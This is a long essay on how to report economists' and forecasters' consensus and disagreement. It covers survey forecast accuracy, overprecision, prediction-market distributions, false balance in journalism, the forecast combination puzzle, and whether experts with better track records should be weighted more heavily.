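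A consensus that adjusts slowly should make similar errors several times in a row. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, looked for this pattern in the mean forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They added half of the previous quarter's error to each forecast for the next quarter. If forecasters had just underestimated growth by one point, for example, the correction raised their next forecast by half a point. With the pandemic years excluded, this reduced the typical error by about 15 per cent for output, industrial production and unemployment. It made almost no difference to the error for consumer price inflation over the full period, but reduced it by 30 per cent from 2022 to mid-2025.

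Most of these gains would have been unavailable at the time, because the official figure needed to calculate the last error had not been published when the survey took place. Liu and Vasnev replaced it with the forecasters' own **nowcast**, an estimate of a current economic figure made before its official release. The best correction then reduced the error for unemployment by 5 per cent and hardly helped with output or industrial production. For inflation after the pandemic, the best correction still reduced the error by 13 per cent, but only with a factor chosen in hindsight. A factor estimated from past data made those forecasts slightly worse. So the consensus has a predictable flaw, but a model that corrected for it in real time would probably gain little.

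It is also hard to do much better than the consensus with a different method. Faust and Wright (2013) find that survey forecasts of inflation often outperform sophisticated econometric models. Very simple methods are harder to beat. Liu and Vasnev note that it is notoriously difficult to improve by more than a few per cent on a simple average, or on a variation of the assumption that inflation will stay where it is.

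Households come surprisingly close to the professionals at forecasting inflation. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared the professional survey's median year-ahead inflation forecasts with those of American consumers polled by the University of Michigan, from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had the lower average squared error, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.284). The two groups were about equally well calibrated. The professionals were significantly better at *discrimination*, or telling periods of higher inflation from periods of lower inflation (p = 0.037), while the consumers' forecasts showed no clear sign of that ability. A consensus of professionals therefore contains information that a poll of consumers may lack, even if comparing their average errors doesn't reveal it.

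That comparison leaves out the inflation that followed the pandemic. In early 2021, most professional forecasters expected American inflation to stay fairly close to the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target. By the end of the year, consumer prices were rising faster than at any time in almost four decades. A few prominent economists, including the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, had warned that heavy government spending could overheat the economy, but a report that gave only the majority view would have omitted their warning.

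Forecasters then made the opposite kind of mistake. In late 2022, after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, most economists in the major polls expected a recession within a year. The American economy grew throughout 2023, and the NBER committee has identified no recession since the one in 2020.

Most forecasters underestimated inflation in 2021, probably because they had drawn the same lesson from years of low inflation. If their errors had been independent, the low guesses and high guesses would have partly cancelled out. The 2023 miss counts less heavily against the forecasters. Many had put the chance of a recession above one half but well below certainty, and anyone deciding whether to hire could not tell that from "economists expect a recession."

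### Other social scientists' forecasts

Social scientists outside economics have also struggled to beat simple methods. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments on 12 American measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, party support, and racial and gender bias. In the first, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of past data and forecast monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast values from November 2020.

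The organisers compared the researchers' forecasts with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk that resamples past changes, and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the researchers were significantly more accurate than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, they were significantly more accurate than all three on five, but their errors on political polarisation were about twice those of the straight-line trend. The organisers also recruited 802 members of the public for the first tournament. The researchers did significantly better than this group on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation, and no better on the other eight.

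These results describe the typical team, and an average of all the teams' forecasts would normally be more accurate. The first year of a pandemic was also unusually hard to forecast. Still, the tournaments cast doubt on whether people who can explain a social trend can also predict it. Researchers with expertise in the subject were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data.

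### Causal claims and the research behind them

These records help a model decide how much confidence to place in a majority forecast. For instance, a forecast about whether there will be a recession next year deserves less confidence than one about next quarter's growth, because forecasters have done much worse at predicting recessions that far ahead. Such records are possible because, as Goldman points out, a novice can later check a prediction they couldn't have made themselves. Few people could work out the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. A causal claim about minimum wages can't be checked by simple observation in this way.

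So no one can count how often economists are right about such claims, which makes Condorcet's 60 per cent a guess. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that experts are unlikely to be wrong more often than right for long, since people who discovered this could reverse their answers. But they would need feedback to discover it, and feedback on causal questions is slow and disputed.

A majority's authority on a causal claim has to come from the research its members have read. If 40 economists all rely on the same five studies, their agreement carries roughly the weight of five studies plus 40 informed readings of them. If all five compare neighbouring states in the same way and that method is flawed, all 40 economists may be wrong for the same reason. Agreement is more persuasive when researchers have used different data and methods and others have tried to find mistakes in their work.

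A literature can also lean one way for reasons unrelated to the truth. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A novice who counted the company-funded reports would find a large and misleading majority. A model can check who paid for the main studies and whether they share a method more easily than the café owner can.

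The question of whether the state *should* raise its minimum wage may not have a correct answer in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this depends partly on the wording and partly on what one thinks "should" means. A majority can be right or wrong about whether a policy would raise the incomes of the poorest tenth of workers. But if economists are asked which policy they prefer, there is no correct answer for the majority to find, and a larger panel would only measure their preferences more precisely.

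## What does the spread of views add, and what can it hide?

Suppose the café owner expects a second shop to earn $40,000 next year if the economy grows and to lose $100,000 if there is a recession. The lease makes money on average only if the chance of a recession is below about 29 per cent (40,000 ÷ 140,000). Seven of the ten invented forecasters put the chance below one half, so a report of the majority view would encourage the owner to sign. But five of the ten, including two of those seven, put it above 29 per cent, and at those chances the lease would lose money on average.

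Reporting the spread would let the owner see this. It would also help readers with other thresholds, such as someone who would lose their home if they lost their job, and who starts to worry at 10 per cent. A model seldom has information about what its readers stand to lose, which is a good reason to give them the distribution.

### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Manski argues in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that policy analysts regularly express certainty about a policy's effects when their predictions depend on assumptions they can't support. He uses "incredible" to mean "not believable".

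One of Manski's main examples is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose economists estimate how proposed laws would change the federal budget. For the 2010 health-care reform, they gave Congress a single figure for the effect on the deficit over ten years, with no range. That figure depended on how millions of employers, insurers and patients would respond to rules that did not yet exist. Congress wants one number and both parties accept the CBO as referee, so everyone treats the figure as accurate. Manski calls this "conventional certitude" and doesn't accuse the CBO's staff of incompetence.

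Analysts can also be certain of opposite things. Two studies from the 1990s reached conflicting conclusions about whether attacking the supply of cocaine was good value for the United States. Each gave precise estimates, but they made different assumptions about the drug market. Anyone who read only one of them would have thought the matter settled. Manski calls such cases "duelling certitudes". Reporting the spread of views at least shows readers that the analysts disagree.

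In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) examined reasons that economists give for reporting single figures, and concluded that they have some appeal in limited contexts but do not justify a general practice. One of them is the usual objection to ranges, that busy people want one number. In a story that Manski repeats, perhaps apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle when an economist offers him a forecast as a range.

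### Experts can agree and still be unsure

Manski wants analysts to report how much they don't know. The range of expert opinion measures this only partly, because disagreement and uncertainty are different, as with the economists' forecasts about AI.

A formula separates the two. Treat each forecaster's view as a distribution, with a mean (the central forecast) and a variance (a measure of how unsure the forecaster is). If every forecaster counts equally, the combined distribution has

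total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term is the forecasters' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. If we pick a forecaster at random and then draw an outcome from that person's distribution, the result varies partly because forecasters disagree and partly because each is unsure, which is why the two terms are added.

Here are two invented panels of five forecasters, who predict next year's growth in output:

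| | Central forecasts (%) | Each forecaster's standard deviation | Average individual variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.02 | 2.27 |
| Panel B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

If the forecasters' distributions are bell-shaped, each member of Panel A sees a 7 to 12 per cent chance that output will shrink. But a spread report would give only the range of their central forecasts, 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, and the café owner would probably conclude that the economy was safe. Panel B's range of 0 to 4 per cent looks much more alarming, although its total variance is slightly smaller than Panel A's. Like Manski's duelling analysts, Panel B's members are each fairly sure of their forecasts, but those forecasts differ so much that most of them must be wrong.

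The formula also works for yes-or-no events, where a forecast with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The ten recession forecasts average 35 per cent, so their total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Disagreement contributes only 19 per cent of that, even though the forecasts range from 10 to 70 per cent. The rest comes from the uncertainty within each forecast.

The disagreement term can also be small simply because forecasters share data and models, which doesn't make the future any easier to predict.

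### How unsure forecasters are, and how unsure they should be

The formula requires each forecaster's full probability distribution, which few polls collect. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is an exception, because its participants give a central forecast and also assign probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to ranges of possible growth and inflation.

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) were among the first to compare disagreement with uncertainty in these answers. They found that the spread of central forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty forecasters expressed, although for inflation the two often rose and fell together. Rich and Tracy (2010) later found mixed support for that link in the American survey, and their 2016 study with Abel and Song found little in the European Central Bank's version. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) review both surveys in *Surveys of Professionals*.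 Disagreement nevertheless remains one of the most popular substitutes for uncertainty, according to *Acknowledging Uncertainty in Economic Forecasting*, probably because central forecasts are much easier to collect.

Even with the full distributions, a model could combine figures that don't belong together. *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) re-examines an earlier finding that a forecaster's central forecast doesn't always match the probabilities the same person gives. A model that took its central figure from one set of answers and its range from the other might describe a view that few of the forecasters hold.

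The stated ranges may also be too narrow. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, compared forecasters' stated uncertainty with the size of their later errors. The two roughly matched on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones, according to a post on Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reported that the data ran from 1982 to 2022 and that forecasters were too sure about conditions a year or two ahead.

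Campbell and Moore found a larger gap in 16,559 forecasts made in the same survey since 1968, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Forecasters were 53 per cent confident on average but right only 23 per cent of the time, and when they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call this **overprecision**, or giving ranges or probabilities narrower than one's accuracy warrants. An abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reported that the forecasts showed little optimistic bias, so a reader would have to widen the range in both directions rather than just assume slightly worse outcomes.

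A rough calculation suggests how much forecasters understate their uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed and centred on the forecast, a range with a 53 per cent chance of containing the outcome extends 0.72 standard deviations either side. For that range to contain the outcome only 23 per cent of the time, the true standard deviation would have to be about two and a half times what the forecaster thought. This correction is probably too large for short-run forecasts, given Del Negro's results. Campbell and Moore's averages combine many kinds of forecast, and a forecaster who favours a narrow range can miss it by a tenth of a point.

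One possible cause of this overprecision is that forecasters trust their own information too much. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) separated the effect of public news on survey participants' forecast revisions from the effect of information only the participants had. They attribute the forecasters' biases to overconfidence in that private information. Whatever the cause, a model that faithfully reports forecasters' ranges will also pass on their overprecision.

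### Spreads from a betting market

Prediction markets offer another kind of spread, from people with money at stake. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders can buy a contract that pays one dollar if consumer prices rise by more than 0.3 per cent in a given month. A price of 35 cents suggests a probability of about 35 per cent. If the contracts for more than 0.2 per cent and more than 0.4 per cent cost 60 and 15 cents, subtracting neighbouring prices gives a distribution: 40 per cent for a rise of 0.2 or less, 25 per cent for 0.2 to 0.3, 20 per cent for 0.3 to 0.4, and 15 per cent for anything higher.

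Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, built such distributions at times from 30 days to one hour before 46 releases of American consumer price inflation and 39 of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, and compared them with the median forecast in Reuters' poll of economists. When inflation had come in above the Reuters forecast one month, the market's average for the next month did not move away from the economists' new forecast. But each surprise of 0.1 percentage points raised the market's probability of inflation above 0.3 per cent by about 4.7 percentage points, even after allowing for the new forecast. A reader who saw only central forecasts would have missed this added risk.

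Angelini also tested warnings of high inflation, defined as a monthly rise of more than 0.4 per cent, which happened in 13 of 40 releases. An hour beforehand, the Reuters median and the market's average were each above 0.4 for eight of the 13, with no false alarms. A rule that gave a warning when the market's probability of high inflation reached 50 per cent caught ten, with one false alarm. A probability of at least one half means that the market's *median* is at or above 0.4, so the test mostly compares a median with an average, although Angelini presents the two extra catches as a benefit of watching the tail of the distribution.

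Traders can be overprecise too. Angelini sorted the snapshots from a week before each release by how likely traders thought high inflation was. In the lowest third, their average probability was zero to three decimal places, yet high inflation followed in five of 25 cases. In the lowest third an hour before the release, it followed in two of 26. Traders did well in the highest third an hour beforehand, where they gave high inflation an average probability of about 61 per cent and it followed 58 per cent of the time.

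Fees, thin trading and traders' attitudes to risk all affect prices, so a price isn't a pure probability. You also can't tell from a price whether traders disagree or are all unsure. The markets are also little help with the café owner's other questions. Angelini could build distributions for only 13 events on output or recessions, and no exchange can pay out on a causal claim that may never be settled.

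### One economist from each side

Journalists often convey disagreement by quoting one expert from each side. This is **false balance** when the sides get equal room but the evidence or the experts are not evenly divided. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether also printing how many experts take each side fixes the problem.

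Koehler gave 393 Americans one of four statements from the Clark Center panel, along with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, with labels that made the selection clear. Two of the statements had wide support. For example, 93 per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. The other two divided the panel. For example, 38 per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27 per cent were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed.

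For the two statements with wide support, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. For the divided statements, the comments made little difference. So quoting both sides probably does no harm on the minimum wage, but on the carbon tax it misleads people even if the model also reports the 93 per cent figure.

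The effect of the comments varied with the question. Koehler asked how likely two randomly chosen panellists were to share an opinion. The right answers are about 87 per cent for the carbon tax and 35 per cent for the minimum wage. The comments made participants see less of a difference between the two issues, both on this question and on a general rating of agreement. But when participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). That question is the closest to reading a number off the table, so perhaps readers still used the count to answer it, even though the comments had weakened their general impression of how much the experts agreed.

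In three similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was largest when participants had to rate each quotation before judging the film. Quotations may therefore matter more in ordinary reading, where they attract more attention than a table does. Koehler suggests testing whether it helps to quote experts in proportion to their numbers. For the carbon tax, that would mean quoting about 46 supporters for each opponent, which is more than most readers would finish.

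Stating the consensus plainly can help, even if it doesn't solve the problem completely. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasising how widely experts agree. A chatbot whose developer wants it to sound balanced could at least put the vote count first and say how lopsided it is, though in Koehler's study the order of the table and comments had no clear effect on how much agreement people perceived.

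Hearing both sides can still help people decide whether a claim is true. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after two AI systems had argued opposite sides, or after a single AI adviser had argued for one. Debate raised accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent overall. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy reached 69 per cent after a debate and 64 per cent after advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that a debate works better than an honest summary. The experiment also measured whether people judged claims correctly, whereas Koehler measured whether they knew what experts think. A model could give the arguments on both sides at length without implying that economists are evenly split, provided it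 treats whether a claim is true and what economists think of it as separate questions.

### Does economists' agreement change minds?

A reader can understand a consensus and still reject it. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) asked representative samples of about 1,000 American households 19 policy questions from the Clark Center panel. The share of households that agreed with a statement differed from the panel's by an average of 35 percentage points, and the gap was widest where economists agreed most.

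Some respondents first heard that "nearly all economic experts agree" with a particular answer. Among those who heard this, 26 per cent supported a carbon tax over car standards, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not. Similarly, 51 per cent believed that the North American Free Trade Agreement had benefited Americans, compared with 46 per cent. The message seems to have backfired for the claim that stock prices are hard to predict, with which 42 per cent of those who heard it agreed, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not.

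To test whether people's assumptions explained their views, Sapienza and Zingales asked supporters of car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17 per cent said they would. Of those who explained why not, 51 per cent did not trust the government to return the money, and 14 per cent did not trust experts. Economists tend to assume the refund will happen when they call the tax cheaper than car standards. A model that reports only their consensus omits this assumption, which many people doubt.

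Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues, which is close to reporting the spread of views. Respondents had tepid trust in economists and changed their opinions by a small to moderate amount. Meyers (2019), in *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion*, repeated the test with 204 people and asked for their views before and after telling them the consensus view. They moved towards the consensus on trade with China, but no further when told it came from economists than when told it came from the general public.

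In later experiments, Meyers first asked people to explain in detail how something worked, which usually showed them how little they knew. The extra influence that economists' opinions had on them, compared with the public's, then more than doubled. It would be impractical for a model to ask this of users before each answer, but the result suggests that some people disregard economists because they overrate their own understanding.

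Reporting the spread is meant to inform the café owner, who may have good reasons to disagree with economists, so none of this is a strong argument against it. But it means a developer can't judge whether users understood an answer by whether they changed their minds.

### What a range does to trust

Communicators often worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Early research gave mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

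Larger experiments are more reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reported four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, with texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. People's prior beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered their trust in the number, but it had no effect on their trust in the source.

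So a model that writes "between 10 and 70 per cent, with a median of 27.5" probably loses little trust, and may lose less than one that writes "economists are uncertain". But these experiments tested reactions to uncertainty about facts and statistics. Readers may lose more trust when the range comes from experts who contradict one another.

Where a chatbot marks its uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* compared uncertainty marked on individual words or word fragments, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Marks on relations and marks on the whole answer both made people less confident in their own final answers. But people who saw marks on relations also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on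 the AI's account of where it might be wrong.

Citing a source can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also raised trust in answers that the sources only weakly supported. A spread report that names a poll and gives percentages may therefore persuade the café owner even when the model has misreported them.

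## Should experts with better track records count for more?

If a few forecasters have usually been right about recessions, the café owner would want to hear more from them than from the rest. To produce a track-record-weighted report, someone scores each forecaster's past forecasts against what happened, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then multiplies each new forecast by the forecaster's weight and adds up the results. The score could be the Brier score for probabilities, or the average squared error for numbers such as growth. A common rule sets each weight in proportion to one divided by the average squared error, so a forecaster with half the average squared error of another gets twice the weight.

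The arithmetic is easy, but economists have struggled since the 1960s to make it beat a plain average.

### Perfect weights and estimated weights

Bates and Granger started this line of research in 1969. The economist Graham Elliott compares their idea to choosing an investment portfolio, where the amount of each share to hold depends on how risky it is and how closely it moves with the others.

Suppose Ada and Ben both forecast growth. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Ada's errors have a variance of 1.0 and Ben's a variance of 1.2. If Ada gets weight *w*, the error of the combined forecast has variance

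*w*² × 1.0 + (1 − *w*)² × 1.2

The combined variance is lowest when 2*w* = 2.4(1 − *w*), which gives Ada a weight of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.545, and Ben 0.455. The variance is then 0.545, against 0.550 (2.2 ÷ 4) with equal weights. Weighting the two forecasts equally reduces the variance by almost half compared with using Ada's alone, and using the best weights instead reduces it by less than a further 1 per cent.

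Nobody knows the true variances, so the weights have to be estimated from past errors. If Ada's weight is off by more than 0.045, the result is worse than a plain average. With ten years of quarterly forecasts, and bell-shaped errors that are independent from one quarter to the next, the estimated weight would typically be off by about 0.08. On average, the mistakes in the weights would then reduce accuracy by about three times as much as perfect weights could improve it. It would take about 30 years of data for the estimated weights to do as well as a plain average.

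Shared shocks make the possible percentage gain even smaller. If a surprise such as a pandemic adds the same error, with a variance of 4, to both forecasts, perfect weights reduce the total variance only from 4.550 to 4.545.

When forecasters' errors are correlated, as economists' errors usually are, the best weights also become very sensitive to the estimated correlation. If Ada's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.9, Ada's best weight is 0.94 and Ben's is 0.06. If the correlation is 0.95, Ada's is 1.34 and Ben's is −0.34, so the formula subtracts about a third of Ben's forecast. A small error in the estimated correlation can therefore change Ben's weight from slightly positive to negative. A panel of 41 forecasters has 41 variances and 820 covariances to estimate, but the European Central Bank (ECB) has held little more than 100 rounds of its survey since it began in 1999.

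### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004) coined the term **forecast combination puzzle** for the repeated finding that simple averages outperform more sophisticated combinations. Clemen had already observed in a 1989 review of more than 200 studies that simple averaging often did better than complicated weighting. The example of Ada and Ben explains much of the puzzle, since a plain average gives up a small gain but avoids errors in estimating the weights.

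Liu and Vasnev show the same thing with real forecasts. They took six participants in the American Survey of Professional Forecasters who had answered at least 70 of the 80 surveys from 2000 to 2019. They then compared ways of combining the six participants' unemployment forecasts from 2006 onwards. The worst forecaster had more than twice the squared error of the best, yet the plain average beat five of the six and almost matched the sixth. Combining the forecasts with weights estimated from past data did 3 per cent worse than the plain average.

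The best-known European test, *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013), used the ECB's survey to compare the plain average with several alternatives, including weights based on past performance, estimates of the optimal weights, and averages that drop the extreme forecasts. Only a few of these methods beat the plain average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

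Someone who tries many methods will probably find one that looks good by luck, though. If 20 useless methods each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. After allowing for this, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the improvements would last. Their earlier working paper, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (Kenny, Genre and colleagues, 2010), had reported that the gain for inflation appeared significant even after such an allowance. A model that found only the working paper would describe weighting more favourably than the same economists later did.

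Restricting the weights can help. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* found that optimal weights were workable on the ECB's survey, even with many forecasters, if the weights had to be positive and add up to one. These restrictions rule out negative weights such as Ben's −0.34 and limit the damage from a badly estimated correlation.

Surveys also have missing data because forecasters join, leave and skip rounds. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) report in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* that this makes conventional ways of estimating the weights infeasible. Liu and Vasnev had to fill gaps with earlier forecasts even for their six unusually diligent participants.

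Correcting the average may be more useful than reweighting it. Liu and Vasnev revisit Bates and Granger's original example, which combined two statistical forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The two methods had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had 150. Adding half of each month's error to the next forecast reduced the average squared error to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had made. Liu and Vasnev also applied this correction to the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

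For the six unemployment forecasters, the same correction reduced the squared error of the plain average by 49 per cent. It also improved the average with estimated weights, which then easily beat the uncorrected plain average but was still less accurate than the corrected one. As with the survey-wide corrections, these gains relied on figures that the forecasters did not yet have.

### Where weighting has worked

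The evidence is better outside macroeconomics. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in expert forecasting in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting political and economic forecasts from hundreds of experts and checking them. The typical expert did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. A model that used fame in place of a track record could therefore give the most weight to less accurate experts.

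Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies from 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the project measured their accuracy with the Brier score. Each year it picked out the most accurate volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but most of them stayed well ahead. Part of their lead may have come from working with other good forecasters, so it may overstate the benefit of selecting people by track record alone.

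The project also combined forecasts statistically, giving more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated their forecasts often. It then moved the combined probability further from 50 per cent. One formula for this replaces a probability *p* with *p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which turns 70 per cent into 84. This adjustment makes sense if the forecasters know different things, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. If they have all read the same statistics, as economists often have, the adjustment would only make the forecast too extreme.

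Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method for assessing experts who have no forecasting record. His "classical model" starts with calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one answer should fall below the range, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above it.

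The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with 1, 10, 8 and 1 answers in the four groups scores about 0.97. An expert with five in each group, which puts half the answers outside the 90 per cent ranges, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, because anyone can avoid missing the true answer by giving very wide ranges. But narrow ranges seldom make up for such a low calibration score, so the method gives almost no weight to experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

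Studies in many fields have generally found that Cooke's weights perform better than equal weights. Critics objected that early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which makes any method look better than it is. Later studies set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, and still usually found an advantage. The method seems well suited to economists, whose main fault is often giving ranges that are too narrow, but it requires writing good calibration questions and persuading busy experts to answer them.

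David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed giving weight only to people who improve the group's score. They measure each person's contribution by comparing the group's score with and without that person and averaging the difference over many questions.

Weighting experts by how much they improve the group's average forecast can favour someone whose own forecasts are poor. Suppose four forecasters predict growth of 3 per cent, a fifth predicts 0.5 per cent, and growth turns out to be 2 per cent. The fifth forecast is the furthest from the truth, but including it improves the average by moving it from 3 per cent to 2.5. Each of the other four forecasts makes the average slightly less accurate.

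The same example shows why the method needs many questions. After this one question, only the fifth forecaster would have any weight, and the weighted forecast would be 0.5 per cent, much worse than the plain average of 2.5 per cent. Budescu and Chen reported that, over many questions, their weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. They tested the method on forecasts of current events and then on the ECB's survey, so it may work for economic surveys. But Genre and colleagues' warning about methods that look good on past data applies to this method too.

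### Skill or luck?

Many of the questions in the Good Judgment Project resolved within months, and they covered different countries and subjects. A macroeconomic forecaster answers the same few questions every quarter, and one shock can determine the outcomes of several of them.

Suppose the true probability of a recession is 27 per cent every year. One forecaster always says 27 per cent and another always says 35. The first will have the better Brier score in the long run, but it would take about 490 years for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the second forecaster always said 60 per cent, it would still take about 29 years.

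Luck also produces impressive records. If 40 equally skilled forecasters each year have an even chance of beating the panel's median, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will beat it in seven or more of eight years.

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, tested whether differences in accuracy between the ECB survey's participants from 1999 to 2018 were larger than luck would produce. Some forecasters seemed better at first. However, each year-ahead forecast covers much of the same period as the one made three months later, so a single oil shock can spoil several in a row. After Meyler allowed for this overlap, the best forecasters were not significantly better than the rest. The plain consensus performed best when assessed across all variables and horizons.

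Forecasters can differ in skill even when their track records are too short to show it. D'Agostino and co-authors (2012) developed a test for such differences and applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found little evidence that the best forecasters were more skilled than the rest, but identified a small group who performed very poorly. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) improved the test and reported persistent differences in performance on the same survey. If these findings hold, a model might do better to drop forecasters with consistently bad records than to search for the single best one.

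### When a good record stops being useful

Changes in the economy can also favour different forecasters. Some survey participants do relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones, and they tend to show the same pattern for growth, inflation and unemployment. Someone who always expected inflation near 2 per cent would have had an excellent record by the end of 2020 and a terrible year in 2021. Weights based on the full record would have favoured that person just as their forecasts became badly wrong. Weights based only on recent years would adapt faster, but they would leave even less data to separate skill from luck.

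A good record in one subject may also not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

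Expertise in the subject did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

Todd's comparison is informal, without a common set of questions or a single score for each group. Many of the forecasts also depended on the same underlying trend, so their errors are closer to one large miss than to several independent ones. Some forecasts of AI progress were good. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. But the median forecast for Cybench,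 a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

Even so, Todd's results matter for current economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and the economy included 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records. A model that gave them extra weight because of their success in geopolitics would favour a type of forecaster who has recently underestimated AI. They might still forecast employment better than economists for a given speed of AI progress, but we can't establish that from their record in geopolitics.

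### Causal claims and track records

A track record on causal claims is even harder to build. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* something else does, from causal forecasts, which predict what that thing will cause. For example, states may be more likely to raise their minimum wage when their economies are booming. An economist who forecasts the boom well could then score well by predicting that employment will grow after a raise, while being wrong about how the raise itself affects employment.

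Adding more conditions, such as the state's growth rate before the rise, would bring the question closer to the causal one, but few states would meet them all. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This provides the missing comparison between outcomes with and without the change, but skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to labour markets.

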